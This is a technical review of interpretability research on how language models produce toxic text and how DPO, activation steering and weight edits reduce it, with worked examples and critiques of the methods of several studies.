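MLP(h) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + ... + m_n v_n

Here v_i is neuron i's value vector, which is fixed, and m_i is its activation. In GPT-2, m_i = σ(k_i · h), where the key vector k_i is the neuron's row of W_1. The neuron is most active when the hidden state h points the same way as its key vector. These formulas leave out constants. Llama and other recent models compute the activation from two dot products instead of one, but their MLP output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

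Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed how to interpret a value vector. If a neuron adds m_i v_i to the state, the logit of a word w changes by

m_i (u_w · v_i)

where u_w is the word's vector in the unembedding matrix. The dot product is the same for every text, so a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary for a neuron without running the model. This is the logit lens applied to a weight instead of a hidden state. It ignores normalisation and anything later layers do, so it can mislead in early layers just as the logit lens does.

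In the three-word model, suppose a neuron has the value vector (−0.5, 1). Its dot products are −0.5 with "kind", 1 with "rude" and 0.25 with "the", so it promotes "rude". If the state is (2, 1) and the neuron's activation is 2, the neuron adds (−1, 2). The state becomes (1, 3), and the probability of "rude" rises from 0.19 to 0.67. If the activation is −0.1, the neuron adds (0.05, −0.1) and makes "rude" slightly less likely. GPT-2 and most newer models allow small negative activations.

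Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 top-ranked tokens of randomly chosen value vectors. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The students could assign 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. The value vectors therefore show more structure than random ones, but the students found no pattern for most of GPT-2's top tokens. Geva and colleagues think the students missed some patterns because they saw tokens and word fragments without context.

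The output of a whole MLP block was harder to interpret than its parts. Excluding patterns of function words and punctuation, the students could explain only 12% of its top tokens in GPT-2. In an early toxicity experiment, Geva and colleagues also nearly halved the toxicity of GPT-2's text by increasing the activations of ten neurons. Changing a few neurons can therefore make a model less toxic, but the experiment doesn't show which neurons produce the toxic text.

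### Finding toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a linear probe to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, using the average hidden state in the last layer and about 560,000 online comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe's weights form a vector of the same length as a hidden state, so the unembedding matrix can decode them too. The top tokens were mostly swear words.

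They then compared this vector with the value vector of every neuron and kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promoted swear words, "garbage" and "trash". Another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "unacceptable". Words like "unacceptable" are as common in complaints about abuse as in abuse, so not all of these neurons are toxic in the ordinary sense.

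Lee and colleagues also applied singular value decomposition, which finds a few perpendicular directions that best summarise a set of vectors. The first direction decoded mainly to insults and swear words, and the next two to sexual terms. The third also included "girlfriends" and words for women's bodies. They attribute the presence of these words to the comment dataset and the language model.

To test whether these vectors affect GPT-2's output, they subtracted a multiple of one vector at a time from the last layer's hidden states as the model generated text. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to produce extremely toxic continuations, and scored the results with the Perspective API. The table also includes the model after DPO.

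| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe vector subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Value vector of neuron 770 subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| First shared direction subtracted | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting a single value vector cut toxicity by a third and raised perplexity slightly. After "You are such a piece of", the unmodified model continued with a swear word, while the altered model continued with "work. I've been working on this for a while".

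This test doesn't show that neuron 770 caused the original swear word. Subtracting a vector in the last layer lowers the logits of the words it promotes, regardless of what produced those logits. In the three-word model, subtracting (−0.5, 1) makes "rude" less likely even if the neuron with that value vector was inactive. The experiment therefore works rather like a filter on a list of words. Setting the neuron's activation to zero would test its role more directly.

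### Less toxic text from almost the same weights

For each continuation y in a pair of preferred and rejected texts, DPO compares its probability under the model in training with its probability under the original model:

r(y) = log(p_new(y | prompt) / p_old(y | prompt))

loss = −log logistic(β × (r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

The logistic function converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference in r. At the start the two models are identical, so both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in r becomes log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

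Lee and colleagues created 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations from Wikipedia prompts. GPT-2 generated the non-toxic continuations normally. For the toxic ones, they used a method called PPLM to push GPT-2's activations towards text that their probe classified as toxic. The training data therefore already reflect the probe's classification of toxicity, so it would be unsurprising if DPO changed the model along a direction similar to the probe's.

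Preference training cut toxicity by more than half, from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. That still allows an angle of about 8 degrees, but the lengths of the differences were also tiny, averaging less than 0.00001 for everything except the unembedding matrix. The toxic value vectors had barely moved, and the model's ability to produce toxic text could still be recovered.

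Lee and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of a particular swear word through the layers, on 295 prompts that originally led to it. In the original model, the largest increases came from MLP blocks. After DPO, these increases were much smaller, which gives some indication of where the behaviour had changed.

### Moving hidden states away from toxic neurons

If the value vectors are the same, the neurons' activations must account for the smaller increases. Lee and colleagues found that the toxic neurons had become less active on the same prompts. A neuron's key vector defines the region of hidden-state space where its activation is positive. Lee and colleagues proposed that DPO shifts the hidden states out of these regions without moving the regions.

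For example, a toxic neuron might have the key vector (−1, 1). A state of (1, 2) has a dot product of 1 with the key, which GPT-2's activation function converts to 0.84. If earlier layers shift the state by (0.8, −0.4), it becomes (1.8, 1.6). The dot product is now −0.2 and the activation about −0.08, so the neuron has almost stopped contributing, although its key and value vectors haven't changed.

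At layer 19, the difference between the two models' hidden states pointed in a fairly consistent direction across prompts. Lee and colleagues traced it back to the earlier MLP blocks and were surprised to find that most value vectors had moved in the opposite direction. These changes still produced the difference because most neurons in GPT-2 have small negative activations at any given moment, which reverse the effect of the change. Suppose 100 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training changes each value vector by (−0.08, 0.04). Each neuron then adds an extra (0.008, −0.004) to the state, and together they produce the shift of (0.8, −0.4) that turned off the toxic neuron.

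Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are small and widespread because DPO penalises large departures from the original model. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the penalty. They also didn't test whether toxicity fell because the toxic neurons became less active. The same shift in the hidden states could have caused both, with the toxic neurons contributing little to the fall in toxicity.

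### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model with DPO and recorded every neuron's average activation on the same 1,199 prompts. Then they set the toxic neurons' activations in the original model to their averages after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this would reproduce most of its effect.

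Patching toxic neurons reproduced little of DPO's effect. In Llama, DPO reduced the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while patching the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe reduced it only to 0.488, or 3.1% of DPO's reduction. The share was 2.5% in Gemma, 16.5% in Mistral and 23.9% in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, which required at least one of a neuron's ten top tokens to be toxic. Only 3 to 59 neurons per model qualified, and they accounted for 0.4% to 19.7% of the reduction. The toxic-neuron explanation therefore works best for GPT-2, the model it came from, but even there it leaves about three quarters of the effect unexplained.

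Yang and colleagues then calculated how much every MLP neuron contributes to the toxic direction w, taken from the probe and scaled to length 1:

contribution of neuron i = m_i (v_i · w)

After DPO, the contribution to toxicity fell for 52% to 58% of neurons and rose for the rest. It can fall either because a neuron whose value vector points towards toxicity activates less, or because a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity activates more. For some neurons of the second kind, multiplying the value vector by −1 and decoding the result gives swear words, so increasing these neurons' activations makes those words less likely.

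The neurons with falling contributions form four groups, according to whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its original activation was positive or negative. Patching all four groups had an effect similar to DPO's.

| Toxicity score | Original model | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
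| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

In GPT-2 and Mistral, patching reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because patching left out the neurons whose contributions had risen. Patching only the neurons with rising contributions made all four models more toxic. The probe's direction therefore predicts, to a useful extent, how a change in activations will affect the output.

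The four groups follow largely from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons, so they are not much of a discovery. The selected neurons were those whose contributions to toxicity had fallen, and the value vectors had hardly changed. The selected neurons that point towards toxicity must therefore have lower activations, and those that point away must have higher ones. The evidence for their account comes from the patching experiment, which also has some problems.

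They describe setting each patched neuron to its average activation after DPO, which would seem to hold it constant. Doing this to half the neurons in a model should badly damage its language. Yet Llama's perplexity didn't change, so the description may leave out part of the procedure. There was some damage by another measure, F1, which compares the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences with the real ones, word by word. Llama's F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.207 with patching, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

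DPO raised Llama's average negative log-probability per token from 1.94 to 2.69, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 7 to 15. Some of the fall in toxicity could therefore reflect general damage to the model, although F1 barely changed. In GPT-2, perplexity rose only from about 22 to 23.

The patching also tested only whether reducing the toxic neurons' activations is enough to reproduce DPO's effect. The reverse test would restore these neurons' original activations in the model after DPO. If toxicity returned, DPO's effect would depend on keeping those activations low, even though reducing them in the original model achieves little.

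### How small changes add up

Lee and colleagues had already described DPO's changes as spread across many neurons, but they explain the drop in toxicity differently from Yang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues argue that the small changes keep a few toxic neurons from activating. Yang and colleagues instead think the changes directly reduce the toxic component of the hidden state, with toxic neurons contributing a minor part of the total reduction.

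The second account depends on how many neurons change. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, and DPO changes each one's contribution to the toxic direction by 0.001. If 53,000 contributions fall and 47,000 rise, the falls total 53 and the rises 47, for a net reduction of 6. In the same model, 256 toxic neurons would reduce the total by only 1.28 even if each one's contribution fell by five times as much.

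Such a slight majority could in principle arise by chance, but if each of the 100,000 changes were independently as likely to go up as down, the net change would typically be only about 0.3. This comparison is rough because real neurons all respond to the same hidden states and so aren't independent. Still, it shows that a model can change its output substantially with no obvious pattern in individual neurons. In the four real models, the correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with the toxic direction was at most 0.004.

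Yang and colleagues also tested whether small changes are enough to reduce toxicity by making them without using any activations from a DPO model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, in whichever direction reduced the toxic component. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same score as after DPO, and the other three models became less toxic than their DPO versions. Llama's F1 fell to 0.196, so the method had side effects. It also worked with a toxic direction calculated from ten words, by subtracting the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from that of five swear words.

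This is good evidence that many small changes can have a large effect, but weaker evidence that DPO works this way. Yang and colleagues made all the edited neurons push against toxicity, whereas DPO leaves nearly half of them pushing toward it. They also scored toxicity with Detoxify, whose training data come from the same Jigsaw competitions as their probe's, so a direction found with the probe may be unusually good at lowering Detoxify scores.

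The analysis depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one and away from it along another, so they could no longer assign each neuron to a group. The probe for Llama was also less clearly about toxicity, since its top tokens included "en", "kommen" and "iyah" as well as swear words.

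### Evidence from other models and training methods

No published study appears to have repeated this patching experiment on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Researchers using other methods on related questions have mostly found evidence against an explanation based on a few toxic neurons, but they disagree about how widely the changes are spread.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied general safety in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They used DPO to train only multipliers for the MLP activations, so the value vectors could not change. They then ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. As the model without safety training generated each token, they replaced the activations of the top 20,000 neurons with those of the DPO model on the same text. These neurons were 3% to 6% of the total, but replacing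 their activations recovered more than 90% of the safety improvement. Doing the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

The top tokens of these neurons, which included food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, had nothing to do with safety. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety may involve more complex mechanisms than avoiding toxic words. Twenty thousand neurons is far more than a handful, but far fewer than the half of the network that Yang and colleagues patched. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues copied new activations at every token, and some of those activations may have carried information that other neurons in the DPO model had computed.

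Raina et al. (2025), in *D-STEER*, describe DPO as adding nearly the same vector to the hidden states whatever the prompt, with the change in the upper layers dominated by one direction. Part of the argument for this view is mathematical. For a choice between two next tokens a and b, the difference in log-probability is

log p(a) − log p(b) = (u_a − u_b) · h

so the most efficient way to favour a is to move the final hidden state h along u_a − u_b. But *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that this direction depends on the pair of tokens. Preferring "friend" to "idiot" and preferring "leave" to "die" call for different directions. The formula therefore doesn't imply that DPO adds one common vector, which researchers have to establish by measuring the hidden states.

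The depth of the changes also varies between studies. *Alignment may be localized*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a small group of mid-layer activations carries most of the preference signal. Transferring them from a tuned model to its base version shifted the base model towards the preferred responses. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six preference-training methods across three model families and found the signal in early-to-middle or middle-to-late layers. Differences between models are part of the reason, as suggested by results for small instruction-tuned models in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, which doesn't study DPO. Toxicity-related signals were strongest in the first few layers of TinyLlama and in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B. They appeared in attention blocks as well as MLP blocks, so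 an account based only on MLP neurons may miss part of the mechanism.

Sinha and colleagues found that DPO made preferred and rejected text harder to separate with a linear probe, while two other training methods, KTO and GRPO, made this easier. A newer detoxification method changes the hidden states more directly by training the model to erase toxic information from them. According to *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), it makes larger changes to the weights than the methods it was compared with. When the researchers repeated Lee and colleagues' analysis of key and value vectors, the largest shifts were in the dimensions most and least aligned with toxic directions.

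Even with DPO, the effect on the hidden states depends on how researchers choose the preferred texts. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* compares choosing them with an ordinary text classifier and with probes on the model's own hidden states. Training on the classifier's choices reduced the share of toxic answers from 23% to 11%, and training on the probes' choices reduced it to 14% or 15%. After training with ten probes, the hidden states still separated toxic from non-toxic text almost perfectly, and a newly trained probe ranked a toxic answer above a non-toxic one 99% of the time.

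## Changing the representations to reduce toxic output

As an alternative to preference training, several groups have tried to reduce toxicity by changing a model's hidden states or the weights that produce them, usually without further training. On open models of up to 7 billion parameters, the better-documented methods cut toxicity scores by a quarter to just over a half. Most also make the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

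### Removing a toxic direction

Researchers usually start with toxic and neutral texts, ideally in pairs with the same meaning. They run the model on both and look for one or more directions that separate the hidden states. They then choose layers, alter the hidden states there while the model generates text, and measure the toxicity of the output and the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average neutral state from the average toxic one. If these averages are (1, 1) and (1, 3), the difference is (0, 2), and scaling it to length 1 gives u = (0, 1). The usual intervention then removes some or all of a hidden state's component along u:

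h' = h − b(h · u)u

The strength b is normally between 0 and 1. In the three-word model, suppose the last layer produces the state (1, 2), which makes "rude" the most probable word.

| | "kind" | "rude" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original state (1, 2), logits | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Original state, probabilities | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| State after removal with b = 1, (1, 0), logits | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| State after removal, probabilities | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

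The probability of "rude" falls from 0.51 to 0.19. The logit of the neutral word "the" also falls, from 1.5 to 0.5, because its vector (0.5, 0.5) points partly along u. The probability of "the" stays at 0.31 only because the logit of "rude" fell by more. Before the removal, "the" was 1.65 times as likely as "kind"; afterward it is 0.61 times as likely. In a real model, the removal can shift the logit of every word whose vector isn't perpendicular to u.

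The side effect also appears where there was no toxicity to prevent. In the state (3, 1), "kind" already leads and "rude" has a probability of only 0.09, but removing u still lowers the probability of "the" from 0.24 to 0.18. Removing u can also make "rude" more likely, because it sets the component along u to zero whether that component is positive or negative. In the state (2, −1), which points away from "rude", removing u raises the probability of "rude" from 0.04 to 0.09.

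The same formula can edit weights. Applying it to the value vector (−0.5, 1) gives (−0.5, 0), so the neuron can no longer add anything along u. The embedding and the attention blocks can still add to that direction, so editing the MLP weights doesn't guarantee a hidden state without a toxic component.

### One toxic subspace for all layers

Duan, Yin and colleagues edited MLP weights in this way in *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025). They started with the toxic neurons of GPT-2 medium. Multiplying these neurons' activations by ten made the model's text more toxic, but suppressing them lowered its toxicity score by less than 0.08. The team then set the signs of the activations so that neurons jointly pushed towards a toxic direction, and the score came close to 1. Reversing the signs lowered it towards 0. This fits the finding of Yang and colleagues that toxicity depends on the combined effect of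 many neurons.

Next, the team looked for a toxic direction in each layer's MLP output. In the first layer, the strongest difference between toxic and neutral text decoded to words such as "Painter", "proper" and "favour". In the last layer, it decoded to single letters, punctuation and words like "the". It decoded mostly to swear words only in the middle layers. This is a problem for ProFS, an earlier method that removes a separate subspace from each layer, because some of those subspaces may have little to do with toxicity.

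The five most toxic directions all came from layers 14 to 21 and were nearly parallel. Duan and colleagues conclude that all layers share one toxic subspace. As further evidence, they added 100 times the layer 14 direction to the average hidden states at layers 1 and 24, and both sums decoded to swear words. This is weak evidence because the lens uses the same unembedding matrix at every layer. A large enough multiple of a direction that decodes to swear words will dominate the readout at any layer, whether or not that layer normally uses the direction.

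Their method, GloSS, builds the shared subspace and removes it in four steps:

1. For each of 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, average each layer's MLP output over the text and subtract the non-toxic average from the toxic one. Singular value decomposition then gives several candidate directions per layer.
2. Decode every candidate into tokens and score it by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of offensive words.
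3. Keep the candidates that score well above average, and use principal component analysis to reduce them to a few perpendicular directions.
4. Remove these directions from the value vectors in the chosen layers.

The threshold in step 3 is the mean score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the mean is 0.1, the standard deviation 0.15 and the multiple 2, a candidate needs a score above 0.4. A candidate with five offensive words among its top ten tokens would pass.

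The team tested GloSS on the challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with Detoxify. Toxicity fell from 0.480 to 0.208 in GPT-2 medium, from 0.453 to 0.283 in GPT-J-6B, from 0.465 to 0.352 in OPT-6.7B and from 0.425 to 0.271 in Mistral-7B. Perplexity fell slightly in OPT and rose by 6% to 10% in the other three. Removing random subspaces of the same size had little effect on toxicity and sometimes increased it, so the choice of directions matters. The subspaces were small, from 4 of 1,024 dimensions in GPT-2 to 45 of 4,096 in Mistral.

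The word list biases the method towards swearing and sexual language, and a direction for politely worded cruelty would probably score too low to pass step 3. The method also selects directions that aren't specifically toxic. One of the top directions in GPT-J decodes to "males", "Males" and "Females" along with sexual terms, and one in OPT is similar. Removing these might make the models worse at writing about gender or sexual health, and perplexity on Wikipedia text could easily fail to show that.

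The choice of layers to edit still matters with a shared subspace. In Mistral, editing every layer from the second onwards raised perplexity to 231.7, while starting one layer later gave 9.7. Starting even later usually did less damage but left more toxicity. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a closely related method, tested on models including Qwen3-4B-Base and GPT-J. Removing a larger subspace made text less toxic but harmed the models' other abilities. More training examples improved both results, which the paper attributes to a less noisy estimate of the subspace.

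### Changing the last layer, many layers, or only risky tokens

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, change hidden states during generation and leave the weights as they are. They also find the subspace without comparing toxic and neutral texts. They had each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and scored every continuation with a toxicity classifier. They then removed one token at a time, scored the text again, and labelled the token toxic if the score dropped by at least 0.5. For example, if a sentence scored 0.9 with "idiot" and 0.1 without it, they would label "idiot" toxic.

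For each toxic token, they calculated the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the last hidden state. This is the direction in which a small change to the state would raise that probability fastest. Leaving out normalisation, it is

gradient for token y = u_y − Σ_w p_w u_w

where u_w is the unembedding vector of word w and p_w its current probability. Singular value decomposition of all the gradients then gave the subspace to remove.

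In the three-word model with the state (1, 2), the probability-weighted average of the word vectors is (0.34, 0.66). The gradient for "rude" is therefore (0, 1) − (0.34, 0.66) = (−0.34, 0.34), which points from "kind" towards "rude". Removing that direction from the state gives (1.5, 1.5), and all three words get a logit of 1.5. The logit of "the" doesn't change, but the probability of "rude" falls only to 0.33, rather than to 0.19.

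Singh and colleagues argue that gradients identify causes of toxic output, while earlier methods relied on correlations. They also criticize earlier methods for treating toxicity as a property of individual words. But at the last layer, the gradient depends only on word vectors and current probabilities, so their subspace is largely a summary of the words the classifier reacted to. Scoring whole continuations helps choose those words but doesn't add a representation of insults that don't use them.

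Like the vector subtraction that Lee and colleagues tried, removal at the last layer acts as a filter on words. With P as the matrix that projects onto the subspace,

W_U(h − bPh) = (W_U − bW_U P)h

so the intervention has the same effect as a fixed edit to the unembedding matrix. The model's internal computation changes only after it has chosen a different word and that word becomes part of its input. One of the paper's examples shows the limits of this. After "So, I'm starting to think she's full", unmodified Mistral wrote "of" and a swear word. The altered model wrote "of it", and the toxicity score fell from 0.93 to below 0.001, although "full of it" is a milder form of the same insult.

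| Last-layer removal | Toxicity (%), before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.39, 31.39 | 7.71, 9.19 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29, 25.94 | 8.96, 12.18 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.89, 36.21 | 13.35, 15.31 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54.25, 53.93 | 30.01, 30.16 |

Average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and language understanding barely changed in any of the four models. Perplexity rose by 19% in Mistral-7B and 36% in its fine-tuned version, which were larger increases than with GloSS.

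GPT-2 medium barely responded, perhaps because Singh and colleagues removed 1,024 directions from every model, and this model's hidden state has only 1,024 dimensions. If those directions span the whole space, the formula with their chosen strength of 0.1 turns h into 0.9h, which shrinks all the logits by a tenth and leaves the order of the words unchanged. This is a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, which is that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control. Capacity doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because GloSS more than halved the same model's toxicity by removing four dimensions.

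In Mistral, stronger removal steadily reduced toxicity, but perplexity rose sharply from a strength of about 0.7, so the team chose 0.5. Changing a single early or middle layer had little effect on toxicity, while changing the last layer had the most. The method takes its directions from the last layer, and they should work best in that layer's coordinates, so this result doesn't show that toxicity is concentrated there. The paper is inconsistent about perplexity. Its main text says perplexity stays below 10 for all layers and strengths, but its appendix reports sharp rises when strong removal extends to early and middle layers.

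The team also compared three ways of applying the intervention in Mistral:

| Intervention | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.39 | 7.71 |
| Last layer, at every token | 31.39 | 9.19 |
| Layers 15 to 31, at lower strength | 32.73 | 8.49 |
| Last layer, only when a classifier predicts a toxic token | 28.60 | 8.58 |

Spreading the removal over many layers did less damage but left slightly more toxicity. (The appendix contradicts these figures, describing the multi-layer version as less toxic than the last-layer one in Mistral.) The third version produced the least toxicity and did nearly as well as the second on perplexity. It uses a probe on the last hidden state to decide, for each token, whether to intervene. In the three-word model, it would leave the state (3, 1) unchanged, because "rude" was already unlikely to be chosen.

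This classifier-gated version also used a somewhat higher strength, so its lower toxicity score isn't due to better timing alone. The team measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text, where the gate should rarely open. Perplexity would have stayed at 7.71 if the gate had never opened, so the rise to 8.58 suggests false alarms. Perplexity on Wikipedia is also a poor measure of text quality when the gate opens correctly.

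### Scaling whole blocks and editing their weights

In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh try two blunter interventions on five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The first reduces everything that selected attention or MLP blocks add to the residual stream. To choose the blocks, they average each block's output over 2,500 toxic prompts and over 2,500 neutral ones, subtract one average from the other, and sum the absolute differences. They don't adjust this sum for the usual size of a block's output, so a block with large outputs can rank highly even if toxicity changes those outputs by a small proportion.

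They then multiply the output of each selected block by 1 − s (deactivation) or 1 − s/2 (dampening). An adaptive version reduces a block's output more when a few coordinates account for most of its difference. With s = 0.5, deactivation turns an output of (−1, 2) into (−0.5, 1), while removing the direction (0, 1) gives (−1, 0) and leaves the first coordinate unchanged. Because scaling shrinks every coordinate, it affects more than toxicity, as skipping a layer does.

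The paper claims that deactivation and dampening cut toxicity by 25% on average, but its detailed results for these methods cover only perplexity. Deactivating MLP blocks raised perplexity from 13.0 to 135.4 in one test on Llama-3.2-3B. Adaptive scaling, which the paper presents as a way to avoid this increase, raised it from 13.6 to 139.3 in the corresponding test. The measurements are also very noisy. The reported perplexity of the unmodified Gemma model on a single dataset ranges from 7.7 to 32.5, so small changes after an intervention can't be interpreted.

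There is more evidence for the second intervention, a permanent edit to the matrix that writes a block's output. Let μ_T be the average input to that matrix W on toxic text, and let δ be the direction to subtract. The edited matrix W' produces

W'x = Wx − α × (μ_T · x / |μ_T|²) × δ

for any input x. An input equal to μ_T gets the full correction, αδ, and a perpendicular input gets none. Mathematicians call such a change a rank-one edit, because it can only move the output along a single direction.

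Beniwal and Singh expect neutral inputs to pass through unchanged, but that happens only if the inputs are perpendicular to μ_T. The toxic and neutral texts are paraphrases of each other, so their average inputs are probably similar. If the toxic average is (2, 2) and the neutral average is (2, 1), the neutral one receives 6/8, or 75%, of the correction. A direction that excluded what the two averages share would separate them better.

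The table shows selected results of editing MLP blocks. The unsafe rates are the shares of responses that PolyGuard, an open safety classifier, flagged.

| Model | Layers edited, strength | Unsafe responses, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 2 | 28.2%, 24.8% | 29.9, 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5, 5 | 37.8%, 32.2% | 22.2, 24.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 10, 2 | 44.6%, 29.8% | 17.6, 19.5 |
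| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10, 5 | 44.8%, 38.2% | 18.2, 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10, 20 | 39.8%, 0.0% | 22.2, 9,297.4 |

In the last row, the model had stopped producing coherent language, and PolyGuard found none of its output unsafe. The same settings also made Gemma incoherent, but its unsafe rate rose by 21 percentage points. Incoherent output can evidently lower or raise the unsafe rate. The two Llama rows start from different unsafe rates for the same unmodified model, 37.8% and 39.8%, which suggests that differences of a couple of points could be noise.

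Editing attention blocks gave worse results than editing MLP blocks. In one comparison, MLP edits lowered the unsafe rate measured by PolyGuard by 6.4 points in TinyLlama and 5.6 points in Llama-3.2-3B, while attention edits raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. The paper's interpretation is that MLP blocks encode toxic associations more directly and that disrupting attention may trigger refusals.

Another explanation is that, in attention blocks, the edit may subtract a vector in the wrong coordinates. The team calculates δ from the inputs to the output matrix. For MLP blocks, whose inputs and outputs have different lengths, they multiply δ by W to convert it into the coordinates of the residual stream. According to the paper, they convert it only when the lengths differ, and in attention blocks the lengths are usually equal. Katz and Belinkov needed the same conversion to decode the outputs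 of attention heads.

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that intervening on attention can be useful. It selects a small set of attention heads estimated to be necessary and sufficient for toxic output, and reports up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than competing methods, with no loss of fluency.

In the Beniwal and Singh study, the second classifier, LlamaGuard, had a flagging rate 25 to 40 percentage points lower than PolyGuard's before any edit. By LlamaGuard's measure, attention edits also reduced unsafe output where PolyGuard measured an increase. Beniwal and Singh attribute the disagreement to PolyGuard penalising refusals and evasive answers. But the PolyGuard instructions in their appendix have separate questions for refusal and harmfulness, so this explanation depends on how they combined the answers. They recommend using several classifiers, but with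 disagreement this large, human ratings of a sample would be needed to tell which classifier is more accurate.

### Steering by contrast with another layer or model

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, change the final probabilities and leave the hidden states as they are. They apply the logit lens to intermediate layers, combine some of the readings into a distribution that is meant to favour toxic tokens, and choose words that the model's final distribution favours more strongly than this one does. The score of a token is

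log(final probability / contrast probability)

Suppose the final probabilities of "rude" and "kind" are 0.5 and 0.4, and their contrast probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing final by contrast probability gives 0.625 for "rude" and 2 for "kind". Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.24 and 0.76. Ratios alone could promote absurd words, because a word with a final probability of 0.0001 and a contrast probability of 0.000001 has a ratio of 100. The method therefore considers only tokens whose final probability is a large enough fraction of the highest one.

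The contrast distribution combines three layers:

q_contrast = q_hallucination − q_safety + q_toxic

The "toxic" layer is the one where the hidden states of a safe and an unsafe answer differ most. The "safety" layer is the one whose decoded distribution differs most from that of the toxic layer, and the "hallucination" layer is the one that differs most from the final output. These definitions measure only difference, so a layer can be labeled "safety" without predicting anything safe. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the toxic layer was usually layer 28 of 32, and the safety layers were mostly early ones, where the logit lens is least reliable. As written, the sum can also be negative for some tokens, which leaves its logarithm undefined.

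Finding the toxic layer for a prompt requires both a safe and an unsafe answer to it, which a deployed system wouldn't have. So Dong and colleagues also test a version with a fixed toxic layer for each model. This version generally works slightly less well but needs no example answers.

*CogSteer* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model for contrast and eye-tracking data to help choose where to intervene. Wang and colleagues reduced each of the model's hidden states to a single number and, at every layer, correlated these numbers with how long people looked at each word while reading. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, the correlations were highest in the middle third of the layers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that these layers integrate meaning and are therefore the best place to intervene, and they use a validation set to choose one layer from that third.

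To reduce toxicity, they first fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic comments. At the chosen layer, they compare the attention block's value vectors in the two models, which contain the information that attention gathers from other positions. If v is the original model's vector and v_toxic the copy's, the steered vector is

v' = v − λ^α (v_toxic − v), where λ = 1 + |v_toxic − v|

The method then rescales v' to the length of v. For example, let v = (3, 4), v_toxic = (3, 5) and α = 1. The difference is (0, 1) and λ is 2, so the subtraction gives (3, 2). Rescaling to the original length of 5 gives about (4.2, 2.8). Rescaling reduces how much the change disturbs later layers, but it also enlarges the first coordinate, which the toxic model hadn't changed.

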